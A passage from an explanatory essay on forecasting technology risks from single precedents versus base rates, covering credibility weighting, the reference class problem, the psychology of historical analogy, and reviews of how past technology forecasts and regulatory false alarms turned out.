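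For yes-or-no outcomes, K equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which makes the insurer's weight equal to the w above. With ρ at 0.3, K is about 2.3, so the base rate gets as much weight as about 2.3 precedents.

The beta-binomial model gives the same answer by another route. In this model, each kind of technology has its own unknown chance of disaster, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Given x disasters in n similar cases, the forecast for the next one is

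(a + x)/(a + b + n).

The base rate is a/(a + b), and a + b is the insurer's K. In the example, a is about 0.47 and b about 1.87, so two disasters among five precedents give a forecast of 34%.

### Nearest neighbours

Copying a precedent resembles a method in computer science called nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the past example most similar to a new one and predicts the same outcome. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the number of past examples grows without limit, the method's error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. They assumed that the data were reasonably smooth, but Devroye (1981) proved the result without that assumption in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

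The proof relies on the fact that, with enough examples, the nearest one becomes almost identical to the new case. Both then have the same chance q of a disaster, so their outcomes differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaging this probability over all cases gives the copying loss from the model, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of a case and its nearest neighbour.

The theorem supports using one precedent less strongly than it may seem to, because an error up to twice the best possible can still be large. If R is 20%, the limit on the error is 32%, and the error reaches that limit when every technology has the same 20% chance of disaster. Always predicting "no disaster" would then be wrong only 20% of the time. The theorem also assumes an endless supply of past cases, whereas the closest precedent in a policy debate may not be very close.

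### Choosing a precedent because it ended badly

So far the forecaster has picked precedents without regard to how they ended. Campaigners often pick them because of how they ended, which is called selection on the outcome. Suppose there are ten independent past cases, each with a 20% chance of disaster. The chance that none ended in disaster is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a campaigner who searches all ten has about an 89% chance of finding at least one disaster.

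A disaster found by searching past cases is weak evidence about the base rate of disasters. Suppose that rate is either 20% or 50%. A disaster in a case picked at random is 2.5 times as likely if the rate is 50%. If a campaigner has searched ten cases, the chance of finding at least one disaster is 99.9% at the higher rate and 89% at the lower one. That makes the finding only 1.12 times as likely at the higher rate.

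Selection also weakens the evidence when the cases resemble one another. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, the chance of at least one disaster among ten cases is 60%. A listener who knows only that the campaigner searched ten cases and found a disaster should put the chance of another at 31%, compared with 44% if a single randomly chosen case had been a disaster. If the campaigner then admits that the other nine ended safely, the forecast should fall to 12%, below the base rate.

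### When nobody knows the correlation

The formulas need a value for ρ, and people who argue from precedent rarely have one. If a forecaster gives one precedent a weight w that may be wrong, the expected loss is

v(1 + w² − 2wρ),

which beats the base rate as long as w is less than twice the true ρ. A forecaster who uses 0.3 when the truth is 0.1 has a loss of 0.165 and would have done slightly better to ignore the precedent. One who uses 0.15 when the truth is 0.3 has a loss of 0.149, barely worse than the best possible 0.146. A forecaster who suspects that ρ is around 0.3 but is not sure loses little by using half of it.

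Kahneman and Tversky warned that people tend to overestimate how predictable things are. Outcomes look predictable in hindsight, and people remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. People are also too confident when their evidence is consistent. In one of their experiments, people made nearly the same forecast of a student's class standing from a single B as from an A and a C, but they were much more confident with the single grade. A lone precedent has the same appeal because there is no other case to contradict it.

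Insurers can estimate K from the records of many customers, though according to the actuarial textbook they sometimes choose it by judgment. The equivalent records for technology policy would cover many groups of similar cases with known outcomes.

### When the base rate is wrong

Forecasters also have to estimate p. If they use the average of m unrelated cases from the broad class, the expected loss is v(1 + 1/m), which is 0.168 for 20 cases and 0.192 for five. Even with three unrelated cases, the expected loss is 0.213, still lower than the loss from copying one similar precedent when ρ is 0.3.

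A structural break is a more serious problem because it changes the share of cases that end in disaster. If the rate moves from p to p′ and the forecaster still predicts p, her expected squared error is the unavoidable p′(1 − p′) plus (p − p′)². If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the total is 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%. Collecting more cases from before the change does not help, because they only make her surer of the old rate.

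Three economists wrote in October 1941 that conditions had changed so much since 1935–39 that "relations existing then may not exist at all today". Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) quote them in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* and argue that structural breaks are the main reason economic forecasts fail badly. They show that after the average shifts, even a forecaster with exactly the right model of the past will keep making errors in the same direction until she changes her estimate of the average. If the average stays the same and everything else in their basic model changes, her forecasts become less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

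After a break in the underlying rate, a few new cases can predict better than a long record. If the rate moves from p to p′, forecasting with the average of n unrelated new cases adds p′(1 − p′)/n to the unavoidable loss, while using the old base rate adds (p − p′)². If the rate has risen from 20% to 60%, two new cases beat the old base rate, however many cases went into it. If it has risen only to 30%, it takes more than 21 new cases. Forecasting the same outcome as a single new case beats the old base rate only if the rate has risen from 20% to above about 67%.

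Forecasters who rely on recent cases avoid the effects of old breaks, but a recent break can mislead them badly. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a controlled test with 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each. The researchers made a copy of each series that was identical up to a chosen point and then jumped to a new level. Three methods forecast the last 18 observations:

- Seasonal Naive, which repeats the last season, was unaffected unless the jump fell within that season.
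- NHITS, a neural network that used only the latest 18 observations, was almost unaffected by earlier jumps and strongly affected by later ones.
- AutoETS, a statistical method that fits the whole history, did only slightly worse after any jump that was at least six observations old.

Monthly data provide six observations in half a year, but in a debate about a new technology, six comparable cases since the last big change may take decades to appear.

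## How precedents and reference classes are chosen

The calculation starts from a base rate and a set of similar cases, which people in a debate have to choose. Two honest people can choose differently and reach different forecasts for the same question.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one class may be rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in the 1860s, and in 1949 Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for dealing with it.

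Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the reference class problem with an example. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the attendees are former boy scouts, and three are Canadians. How likely is it that Alfred, an attendee who is both a former boy scout and a Canadian, paid?

| Class | Number who paid | Chance that Alfred paid |
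|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Former boy scouts | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Canadians | 2 of 3 | 67% |

All these frequencies are correct. The obvious solution is to look at Canadian former scouts, but Alfred is the only one there.

These particular figures are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person in both groups, so he must have paid. If 20 people had paid, the payment rates in the three classes would be 2%, 90% and 67%, and counting would no longer show whether Alfred paid.

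Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rules out the whole crowd, because the scouts and the Canadians are both smaller groups within it. The rule doesn't settle which of those two to use, because neither contains the other.

The rule also doesn't specify how narrow a class can get before its statistics stop being reliable. Roth and Tolbert describe an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way. The insurer can include more people by relaxing the match on age, weight or medical history, but each choice gives a different death rate. At Eastport the narrowest class was Eastport itself, which had never received a supertanker. EPA's staff widened the class to one Welsh port, and the consultants widened it to the whole world.

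In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty arises in the other main theories of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency. His solution to part of it is to treat every probability as conditional. Alfred then has no single chance of having paid, only a chance given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian. Hájek conceded that this does not tell anyone which chance to act on.

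### Reference class tennis

In a policy debate, the people choosing the reference class usually have an outcome in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, made this objection in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Yudkowsky's Plato argues that souls survive death because life must come from death as waking comes from sleep. A sceptic named Phaecrinon replies that living and sleeping are different processes. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who thinks his project is special. Phaecrinon asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not relight the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, Phaecrinon does not, and neither can persuade the other.

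Through Phaecrinon, Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for tasks like writing a textbook, where many people have done the same thing, nobody can calculate the result in advance, and people are usually too optimistic. He gives the Moon landing as a case where the inside view works, because engineers understood the parts of a spacecraft well enough to calculate which designs could land there before anyone had done it. He suspects that no method works well for new and poorly understood processes, but thinks that people who argue about causes at least make testable claims. Plato ends the dialogue with the fair point that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

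In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who worked with Green) describes "reference class tennis", in which one side insists that an example belongs in the class and the other side denies it. He argues that the dispute ends once somebody can explain why the cases in the class turned out as they did. His example is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more.

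Targets for school scores failed because schools could gain from distorting their scores and could do it themselves. A central bank that steers the economy towards a target for national output need not fail in the same way. A shoe factory's sales, for example, are too small a part of national output for its manager to bother distorting them. Knowing why the school targets failed makes it unnecessary to settle whether central banks belong in the same reference class as schools.

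Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) objected to the term because people used it for too many different things. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed uses that included reference-class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on his lists of both outside and inside views. He guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. Whatever the true share, he worried that the shared name gives the other practices credit for good results that came from tests of reference-class forecasting. He classed analogy separately, as something like a reference class with fewer cases and weaker similarities, and wanted people to name the method they were using.

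These objections do not show that choosing a class is hopeless. Volunteers in Mellers and colleagues' tournament had to choose a class separately for each question, and those who said they used comparison classes scored better than the others. But the volunteers had a reason to look for the class that predicted best, because the researchers scored their accuracy. A campaigner trying to win a debate has much less reason to do so.

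### Ways to settle a dispute over classes

The two sides of a dispute can agree on a reference class before anyone looks up how its cases ended. This prevents either side from searching through cases for a bad outcome. A campaigner's disaster was such weak evidence because it was found that way. Agreeing first works less well for famous cases, because everybody already knows how they ended, and people can often guess which definition of the class will include the cases that help their side.

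If the sides cannot agree on a reference class, they can average their forecasts. Suppose one side's class gives a 10% chance that parliament will repeal a ban and the other's gives 50%, for an average of 30%. The forecasts can be scored by squared error, where lower is better. If parliament repeals the ban, the two forecasts score 0.81 and 0.25, a mean of 0.53, while the 30% forecast scores 0.49. If the ban stays, they score 0.01 and 0.25, a mean of 0.13, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. Either way, the 30% forecast scores 0.04 better than the mean of the two. This gain always equals the square of half the gap between the two forecasts.

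Someone who can tell which reference class is better should use it, and someone who can't should average the estimates from the classes rather than pick one at random. Averaging gives people a reason to propose extreme classes or many of them, so the list should be fixed before anyone calculates anything.

With enough past cases, the two sides can test their reference classes. Roth and Tolbert's main argument is that two forecasting methods can't both stay credible if they disagree about many cases with known outcomes. Those cases form their own reference class, and its results will count against at least one method. Suppose one side's method gives each of 50 past bans a 60% chance of repeal, and the other side's gives each 20%. If parliaments repealed 20 of the 50, both methods are wrong about these bans, and both sides should move towards 40%.

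If there are only five such bans and parliaments repealed two, the share is still 40%, but the result doesn't rule out either method. The chance of exactly two repeals in five is about 23% if the true rate is 60%, and about 20% if it is 20%. Most technology debates have closer to five precedents than fifty. Roth and Tolbert say their solution works for large numbers of predictions but does not settle the probability of a single event.

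A similar test leaves out one past case at a time, forecasts it from the rest using each proposed class, and compares the Brier scores. According to a University of Kent blog post, the legal scholar Edward Cheng made a related proposal for courts in 2009. He suggested comparing classes using Akaike's information criterion, a score that combines how well a statistical model fits the data with a penalty for each extra quantity the model has to estimate. The penalty matters because anyone can fit past cases perfectly by dividing them until each is in a class of its own.

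### How a precedent comes to mind

People who argue from a single precedent rarely follow such a procedure. Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into several steps: remembering a past case, matching its parts to the present one, drawing a conclusion from the match, and checking that conclusion against known facts about the present.

Different kinds of similarity matter at different steps. Surface similarity means resemblance in visible features, such as the people, places or objects involved. Structural similarity means resemblance in how the parts relate to one another, above all in what causes what. Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler both wore moustaches, which is a surface similarity. Iraq invaded Kuwait and Germany invaded Poland, which is a structural similarity because Iraq and Germany have the same role, as do Kuwait and Poland. The psychologist Dedre Gentner built her theory of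 analogy on structural similarity. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people prefer to match whole systems of causally linked relations rather than separate relations.

Surface features have the most influence when people first recall a precedent. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, summarize experiments in which people mostly remembered past cases that looked like the present one. Once they had a case in mind, they were fairly good at comparing causes and ignoring superficial differences. Someone may therefore reason carefully from a precedent that came to mind because it looked similar, and never think of a better one.

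In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested how far irrelevant resemblances can influence judgment. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a third study, 42 political science students recommended what the United States should do about an imaginary small country under threat from its neighbour. One version hinted at the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials holding a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, though the versions did not differ in anything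 that mattered to the decision. The samples were small and the crisis was fictional, but the football studies found the same effect in people judging their own field.

Memory adds another bias, because people tend to remember unusual events. In the three studies in *The least likely of times* (2005), people asked to recall any instance of an event chose ones as unusual as those chosen by people asked to recall an unusual one. Only the first group made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event. The second group knew their examples were unusual and allowed for it. These forecasts were about feelings, so the result may not carry over to policy, but a person who remembers one technological disaster is in much the same position as the first group.

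People's own lives also affect which precedent they choose. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, report surveys in five American states that asked whether the Iraq war was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. People who were alive during the Vietnam War were more likely than others to choose Vietnam.

### Korea and Vietnam in 1965

Officials seem to choose precedents in much the same way. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) cites the historian Ernest May's finding that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits.

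The most detailed study of one set of decisions is Yuen Foong Khong's book *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines how American leaders decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong used government records and interviews with former officials. The leaders had mentioned the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He concluded that Korea had the most influence. Officials took it to show that American troops could stop a communist attack from the north, but also that pushing too hard would bring China into the war. In Khong's view, this explains why President Johnson escalated gradually instead of withdrawing or ordering the much heavier attacks some of his generals wanted.

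George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that Korea was the wrong precedent for Vietnam. South Korea had faced an open invasion and had a fairly stable government, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and an insurgency. Ball thought the French defeat in 1954 was the better guide. His colleagues replied that the United States in 1965 was not in France's position. Each side pointed out real differences between Vietnam and the other's precedent, and neither had a class of comparable wars that could settle the disagreement.

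Officials may also have reached their conclusions first and looked for a precedent afterwards. Khong answered that they used the analogies in private as well as in speeches, and that the lessons of Korea fit the option Johnson chose in 1965. That is decent evidence, but we can't test what Johnson would have chosen if the Korean War had never happened, and Blair and colleagues still describe the influence of analogies on policymakers as contested.

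### One precedent, two readings

People who agree on a precedent can still disagree about what it implies. Spellman and Holyoak surveyed 122 students in Los Angeles on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler and to name the best Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

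The researchers analysed the 42 students whose answers showed basic knowledge of the war and included a usable match for Bush and for the United States. The students matched Bush and his country like this:

| | United States matched to the wartime United States | United States matched to Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched to Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched to Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In 34 of the 42 answers, the chosen leader had led the chosen country. The choice of country also affected the other matches. Among students who matched the United States to its wartime self, 16 found a match for Saudi Arabia, and 8 of them chose Britain. None of the 7 in the other group did, since they had already matched Britain to the United States.

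Both readings are coherent, but they suggest different responses. Britain declared war two days after Germany invaded Poland, while the United States entered more than two years later, after Japan had attacked it. A student who accepts that Saddam is like Hitler still has to decide whether the America of 1991 resembles the Britain or the United States of that period. The survey dropped two thirds of the respondents, mostly because they gave no match for Bush, so its results describe people who already knew the history reasonably well.

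### What an analogy does to a forecast

Being reminded of a precedent affects forecasts less than the frequent use of precedents would suggest. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments on real events whose outcomes were uncertain. In two of them, participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, or that leniency at Munich had. They then read an invented newspaper article that described American negotiators as either tough or conciliatory towards Iran over its nuclear programme, and estimated how likely Iran was to use the programme for weapons within five years.

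If people simply applied the lesson, those who had read about Munich would be more pessimistic after a conciliatory deal, and those who had read about Versailles would be more pessimistic after a tough one. Neither the 132 Belgian students nor the 392 British adults showed this pattern overall. People who knew little about current events leaned towards this pattern, while better-informed British participants leaned slightly towards the opposite one. Across all four experiments, the lesson shifted forecasts by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a very small effect. The shift was 0.24 for people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average.

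Precedents may help win approval for a policy. Blair and colleagues showed 4,444 Americans imaginary foreign policy crises. In some, the president justified a decision with a historical analogy. On average, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well.

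### Knowing the usual outcome and ignoring it

People sometimes know what usually happens and still choose not to base their forecasts on it. Kelly and Simmons, in *People can take the outside view*, paid online workers five cents for each baseball game winner they predicted correctly. In the first of two studies, 157 people picked the winners of 39 upcoming games. For each game, they also said which team would win most of 101 games between the same teams. Some answered the single-game question first, and others the 101-game question.

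A team that would win most of 101 games against an opponent is also more likely to win any one of them, unless something about that day favours the opponent. Yet almost everyone picked one team as the usual winner and the other to win the single game at least once, and half did so in nine or more of the 39 games. The researchers showed people their contradictory answers and let them choose whether their single-game predictions or their picks for the usual winner would decide their pay. Of those who had predicted the single games first, 94% chose those predictions, as did 78% of those who had picked the usual winners first.

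The second study had 232 people and 15 games to be played later that day. Again, most people who gave contradictory answers wanted to be paid for their single-game predictions, 73% in one order and 58% in the other. Even those who chose the single-game predictions were slightly more confident, on average, that the usual winner would win that day's game.

Thinking about the usual outcome first also improved the predictions. Kelly and Simmons counted a prediction as good if it picked the team with the better record, because a sensible bet can still lose. The share of such predictions rose from 75.5% to 78.3% in the first study and from 82.5% to 89.9% in the second. The usual outcome is easy to find in baseball because every team has a published record and nobody disputes which games belong in it.

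## What large reviews of past technology forecasts and warnings found

Technology debates have no running record of how past predictions turned out. Researchers have to build one from old documents, and the choices they make in building it affect the result.

### Scoring an old claim

To score an old claim, a reviewer starts with the original document, because later accounts often change what the author said, when, and how confidently. The reviewer then decides what would count as the claim coming true, preferably before looking up what happened. Finally, the reviewer estimates the base rate from cases whose outcomes people could have known when the claim was made. The base rate for the forecast of safety at Eastport, for example, would have to exclude the Sea Empress, which ran aground years later.

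*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review of past long-range forecasts, cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii averaged about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was wrong if read strictly. But *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) counts a forecast as a success if the event happens within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. That allows about eight years for a 28-year forecast, so this one would be a success.

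The scorer also needs a baseline for the forecast. In 1972 a forecaster could have known that the level had risen from about 317 to 327 in twelve years. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 350 in 2000, which is 20 too low. The forecast was only 10 too high, so it was good by that comparison, though it missed its date.

Mullins worked for a consultancy, Bryce Space and Technology, and did the study for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked. Her team accepted forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, had already come due, came from an identifiable method and used specific enough language. A standard lexicon gave vague phrases a fixed meaning. Researchers looked for two independent sources on each outcome, and a senior analyst checked their work. Even so, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. One, from 1964, was that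 the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

### What distorts the record

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging whether forecasts came true. Another 1964 forecast in Muehlhauser's list was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Reviewers usually discard such claims, which leaves forecasts from people who wrote precisely and may also have thought more carefully.

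Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so reviewers can count how many came true but can't calculate a Brier score. A forecaster who is right half the time would get a better Brier score for having said 50% each time than for having said 90%.

Hindsight bias affects the people who score past forecasts. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were also told how the event had supposedly ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A scorer who knows that a technology caused a disaster may similarly overestimate how likely the disaster looked beforehand. As a precaution, someone who does not know the outcome can write the resolution criterion and the base rate, though such a person would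 be almost impossible to find for asbestos or the atomic bomb.

Collections of old forecasts also over-represent the famous ones. Muehlhauser found that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing failures. Scoring every usable claim in a fixed set of documents avoids this bias, as long as nobody chose the documents for their successes or failures.

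Scoring only the predictions that have come due creates a bias towards short-range ones. Suppose that, every year from 1980 to 2010, equal numbers of people predicted advanced AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, 21 years' worth of the ten-year predictions have come due, but only 11 years' worth of the twenty-year ones and one year's worth of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions therefore make up 64% of those that can be scored, though they are a third of the total. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a similar example to criticize a study by Armstrong and Sotala, who found that failed AI predictions resembled the whole collection and inferred that recent ones were likely to be just as wrong.

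### Warnings that people acted on

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Vanston, chairman of the forecasting firm Technology Futures, wrote that the best forecasts often never come true for this reason. The cured-meat scare of the 1970s may be an example. Scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in bacon and ham, can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", but Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, thought it looked more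 like good risk management.

Successful prevention can make warnings look much less accurate than they were. Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers. Authorities act on 30 of those and on 20 of the other 60, and their measures work. Harm then follows only 10 warnings, so counting harms gives a success rate of 10% instead of 40%. Leaving out the 50 warnings that authorities acted on gives 10 out of 50, or 20%, which is still too low because authorities acted more often when the danger was real.

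A better test is whether later evidence, such as laboratory work or data from places that took no action, confirmed the hazard itself. This requires a scientific judgment about each case, and people can dispute that judgment.

### Long-range technology forecasts

Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. They could assess 761 and verified the outcomes of 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded by the 30% rule. The team lacked the time or good enough information to verify the other 326. The success rate would be 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded.

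The main forecasting methods did very differently:

| Method | Verified forecasts | Succeeded | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Mullins concluded that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, but with so few documents it is hard to tell whether the method or the writers explain the difference. The three documents that used numerical trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, as did most of Muehlhauser's examples of vague wording.

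Her team had done similar work for the American defence department. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an enlarged version of the study included 1,055 verified forecasts, and short-term forecasts were again the most accurate.

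Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. In Mullins's later study, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, though all of them looked at least ten years ahead. Both studies counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, so the choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. That rule allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Errors in years can therefore grow with the horizon even when the success rate stays level, as it did in Mullins's study.

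Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much higher scores in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army Research Laboratory officials took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings book, papers from an Army project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and their 637 ratings averaged 0.76. Predictions about technologies for collecting and processing information scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protective equipment scored 0.65.

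The criterion explains part of the gap between 0.76 and Fye and colleagues' 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had a tested system, had put one into use even experimentally, or had one on sale by 2020. Forecasts did not have to predict the year of arrival. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", and they excluded vague statements. Most of the statements say that some technology will exist, so a person who said yes to every plausible weapon would also score well under this criterion. The study did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted, an omission that Kott and Perconti call profound.

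In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" to appear by 2000. Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, though about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Mullins's team scored 32 forecasts from the same book and found that 12 had succeeded. If "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of the 100 came true, the Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

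Computing forecasts had a better record, which fits the arithmetic of structural breaks. Albright attributes this to trends towards cheaper and more capable computers that were already visible in 1967 and continued. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate, at 18%. Few forecasts in any of these reviews concern what a government would do about a technology or how much harm the technology would cause, which are the usual subjects of precedent arguments.

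### Warnings later called false alarms

People who oppose a new restriction often cite earlier scares that came to nothing. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked how well such examples hold up. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases described as needless regulation, most of which came from a few authors.

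They accepted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later science gave high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- the US government's plan in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation
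- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

The vaccination plan and the extra corn did not restrict any product, so only two of the four cases fit the usual complaint about overcautious regulators.

The researchers classed about a third of the 88 cases as real risks, including acid rain. They found the evidence unsettled for another third, including mobile phones. Many of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation. They put the claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism in this group because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The scare did damage, and vaccination rates in Britain fell, but it doesn't count as a regulatory false alarm.

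Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the team had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that a study using such criteria could miss actual false alarms. The team's standard was also lopsided, because a case counted as a false alarm only if there was high confidence of no harm, which left unsettled cases off the list. The four false alarms the team found are about 5% of the 88 cases. If later evidence cleared every unsettled case, the share would rise to about 38%.

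Even if all 88 cases were classified correctly, they would not show how often precautionary regulation is needless, because critics had singled them out and the calculation would require a count of all precautionary regulations. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's report, which preceded theirs, consisted entirely of ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms and received no suitable ones. Neither collection is a random sample, so comparing their sizes would not show which error is more common. The study does show that cases known as false alarms often don't deserve that reputation, so anyone who cites one as a precedent should check it first.

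### What regulations were expected to cost

Opponents of regulation also predict its costs, and governments publish estimates before adopting major rules. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared such estimates with later assessments of the same rules, most of them American. The estimates overstated total costs much more often than they understated them.

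Total costs were overestimated largely because the rules had less effect than the agencies expected, in part because firms did not fully comply. The predicted benefits were therefore probably too high as well, so the overestimates do not simply show that regulation is cheaper than people fear. For rules from the environmental and workplace-safety agencies, the estimated cost per unit of pollution or hazard removed was too high about as often as it was too low. Rules that gave firms economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Their unit costs were consistently overestimated, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. A campaigner who cites one regulation that cost less than predicted as a precedent would need to know whether innovation lowered its cost or the rule had less effect than expected.

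### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month, four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

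By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

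Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to four results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
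| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than forecasting 50% every time. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

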